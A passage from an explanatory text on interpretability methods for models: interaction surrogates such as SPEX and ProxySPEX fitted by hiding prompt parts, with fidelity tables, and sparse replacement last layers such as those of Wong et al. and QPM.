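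4. Do the same with two more sets, which group the weights differently. Subtract every decoded weight from its group in each set. This may leave another group with a single large weight, so repeat until no more weights turn up.

With the settings in the main experiments, a prompt of 93 to 215 parts takes 31,488 runs of the model, and one of 974 to 1,992 parts takes 43,008. The number of runs grows slowly with prompt length, but even a prompt of 11 parts takes 16,128. Only 2,048 different selections of 11 parts exist, so an analyst with a short prompt would do better to run the model on all of them.

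The table shows the surrogates' R² on 10,000 new random selections per prompt. The additive surrogate is a linear regression on single parts. A dash means that fitting every pair would have taken too much computation. A small classifier judged the film reviews, and a three-billion-parameter Llama model answered the questions.

| Task | Length | Additive | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
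| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| Questions about several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Questions about several articles | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| Questions that need counting or sorting | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
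| Questions that need counting or sorting | 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |

SPEX beats the additive surrogate in every row, but where a model with all pairs was feasible, that model achieved most of SPEX's improvement and once did slightly better than SPEX. The main exception is the short set of articles, where answering a question can require up to three sentences. On long prompts, SPEX's lead is smaller and much of the variance remains unexplained. Its surrogates for the longest reviews had about 82 terms on average, fewer than one for every ten words. The classifier may rely on few words, or it may have many effects too weak for SPEX to detect.

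### Fewer runs with boosted trees

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adds the assumption that interactions form a hierarchy. If a group of three words has a large weight, smaller groups of the same words usually have large weights too. Boosted trees are good at finding these patterns because they build interactions one split at a time. The method hides parts of the input at random, trains boosted trees to predict the model's outputs, converts the trees into weights on products and keeps the largest weights. About 200 terms matched the trees' fidelity on film reviews and on images with captions.

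On these two tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and its fidelity was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a lasso on single parts. However, the final surrogate is derived from trees that only approximate the network, so it lacks any interaction that the trees miss. In a simulation with interactions among five features and no smaller ones, the trees did badly, for the same reason that a search choosing one split at a time can't find parity.

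The direct evidence for a hierarchy is weaker than it looks. Butler and colleagues list the terms with the largest weights, remove one part from each, and check whether the smaller term is also on the list. It was more than 80% of the time. But removing the word from a single-word term leaves the constant, which is normally on the list, so single-word terms pass automatically. A list with the constant, 60 single words and 39 pairs would score about 80% even if only half of the words in the pairs were on it. The fidelity results support the method better.

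### One prompt at a time

The surrogate describes only one prompt, whichever method produces it. A large weight for "never" in one review doesn't carry over to the next, where the word may have a different role. Explaining that next review takes thousands of new runs.

Even for a single prompt, high fidelity on random selections of words may not extend to the complete text. A random selection from a 200-word review almost always keeps between 80 and 120 words. The surrogate therefore learns from texts missing about half their words, while the reader wants to know about the complete text. This is why LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original.

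Testing the surrogate by changing the full prompt is therefore important. Kang and colleagues did this with a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The Llama model answered correctly 11.8% of the time. The surrogate had negative weights on many words in the prompt's final remark, which was about not having stretched before pulling the lever. Removing the remark raised accuracy, as these weights would suggest, but only to 20.8%.

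The same methods work on images. The researchers divided a photo of a dog playing with a basketball into 48 patches and blurred different subsets of them. Patches of the dog interacted positively with patches of the ball, so the model's description of the scene depended on seeing both. Patches of different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other, because once one part is visible, another adds less.

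### Replacing the last layer

Many classifiers end with a linear layer. The earlier layers, or trunk, turn a photo into a list of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them for each class:

score for class c = b_c + Σ w_cj hⱼ(x)

An analyst can treat these numbers as features. This avoids templates and placeholders, and the same weights apply to every input. The trunk of ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 outputs, so covering the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, takes about two million weights.

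Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the trunk unchanged and fitted a new last layer with the elastic net, which combines the lasso's penalty with one on squared weights. On ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate classifier. The version they studied in detail was 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.0% for the original network.

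Reading only the largest weights of the original layer would not have worked as well. With only the ten largest weights per class, accuracy fell to 58.5% for the original layer and 69.8% for the sparse layer. The gap was wider for a language model that judges film reviews, where the original layer with its five largest weights was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 90% for the sparse layer.

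Wong and colleagues fitted the new layer to the true labels, so an analyst who wants to describe the original network would have to refit it to the original layer's scores. The original layer is already linear and gives those scores exactly, so the only reason to fit another is to use fewer features. The analyst can therefore measure exactly how much dropping each feature reduces fidelity.

The weights are now readable, but a weight of 0.3 on feature 1,417 can't be interpreted without knowing what that feature detects. The researchers used LIME to find the words or image regions that activate a feature, and also generated images that activate it strongly. For standard image networks, these generated images are often hard to interpret. The paper's main examples come from a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. Its features look more natural, but its accuracy on ImageNet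 is only 61%.

In a test of whether people could use these pictures, annotators saw five features of an unnamed class and their weights, then guessed which of three photos the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original layer. Chance was 33%.

The method also revealed a possible fault in a classifier of toxic comments, which may treat words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs that a comment is not toxic. Its developers had trained it not to treat such words as signs of toxicity. In the version with a sparse layer, they made up 43% of the words associated with features for *non-toxic* comments. Adding "christianity" to three toxic comments lowered their scores from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, which changed their classification to non-toxic. The lower scores support the suspected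 fault, but the comments started just above the cut-off of 0.5, so even a small effect could change their classification.

Later methods need even fewer features. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet using 0.24% of the last layer's weights, which would be about five features per class if the layer has 2,048 features. QPM, a method described in *MonoQPM* (2026), allows only weights of 0 and 1, so the score for a class is typically the sum of at most five features. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts QPM to a large general-purpose vision network by adding a step that transforms the network's features beforehand.

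QPM also retrains the features after assigning them to classes, which pushes them towards general concepts that several classes share. This should make them easier to interpret. The result can be used directly as a readable classifier, but it can't explain an existing network, because retraining changes the trunk and the features are no longer the ones that network uses.

### Choosing between the three

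| Features | What one set of weights covers | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in constructed prompts | One family of cases, such as loan applications from a template | The effect of anything nobody varied, including the wording |
| Visible and hidden parts | One prompt | Other prompts, and why certain parts interact |
| Outputs of the trunk | The whole task | What each feature detects, and how the trunk computes it |

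The choice of method often depends on what access to the model is available. Constructed prompts require only the model's answers, so they also work on commercial models. Hiding parts of a prompt takes thousands of runs and usually requires the probabilities behind the answers. Replacing the last layer requires access to the network itself.

An analyst can also hide parts of a single input to find features to add to a template. Suppose this shows that the words "legal expenses" lower the model's score for one loan application. The analyst can then add the purpose of the loan to the template, vary it along with income and credit score, and estimate its effect across thousands of applications.
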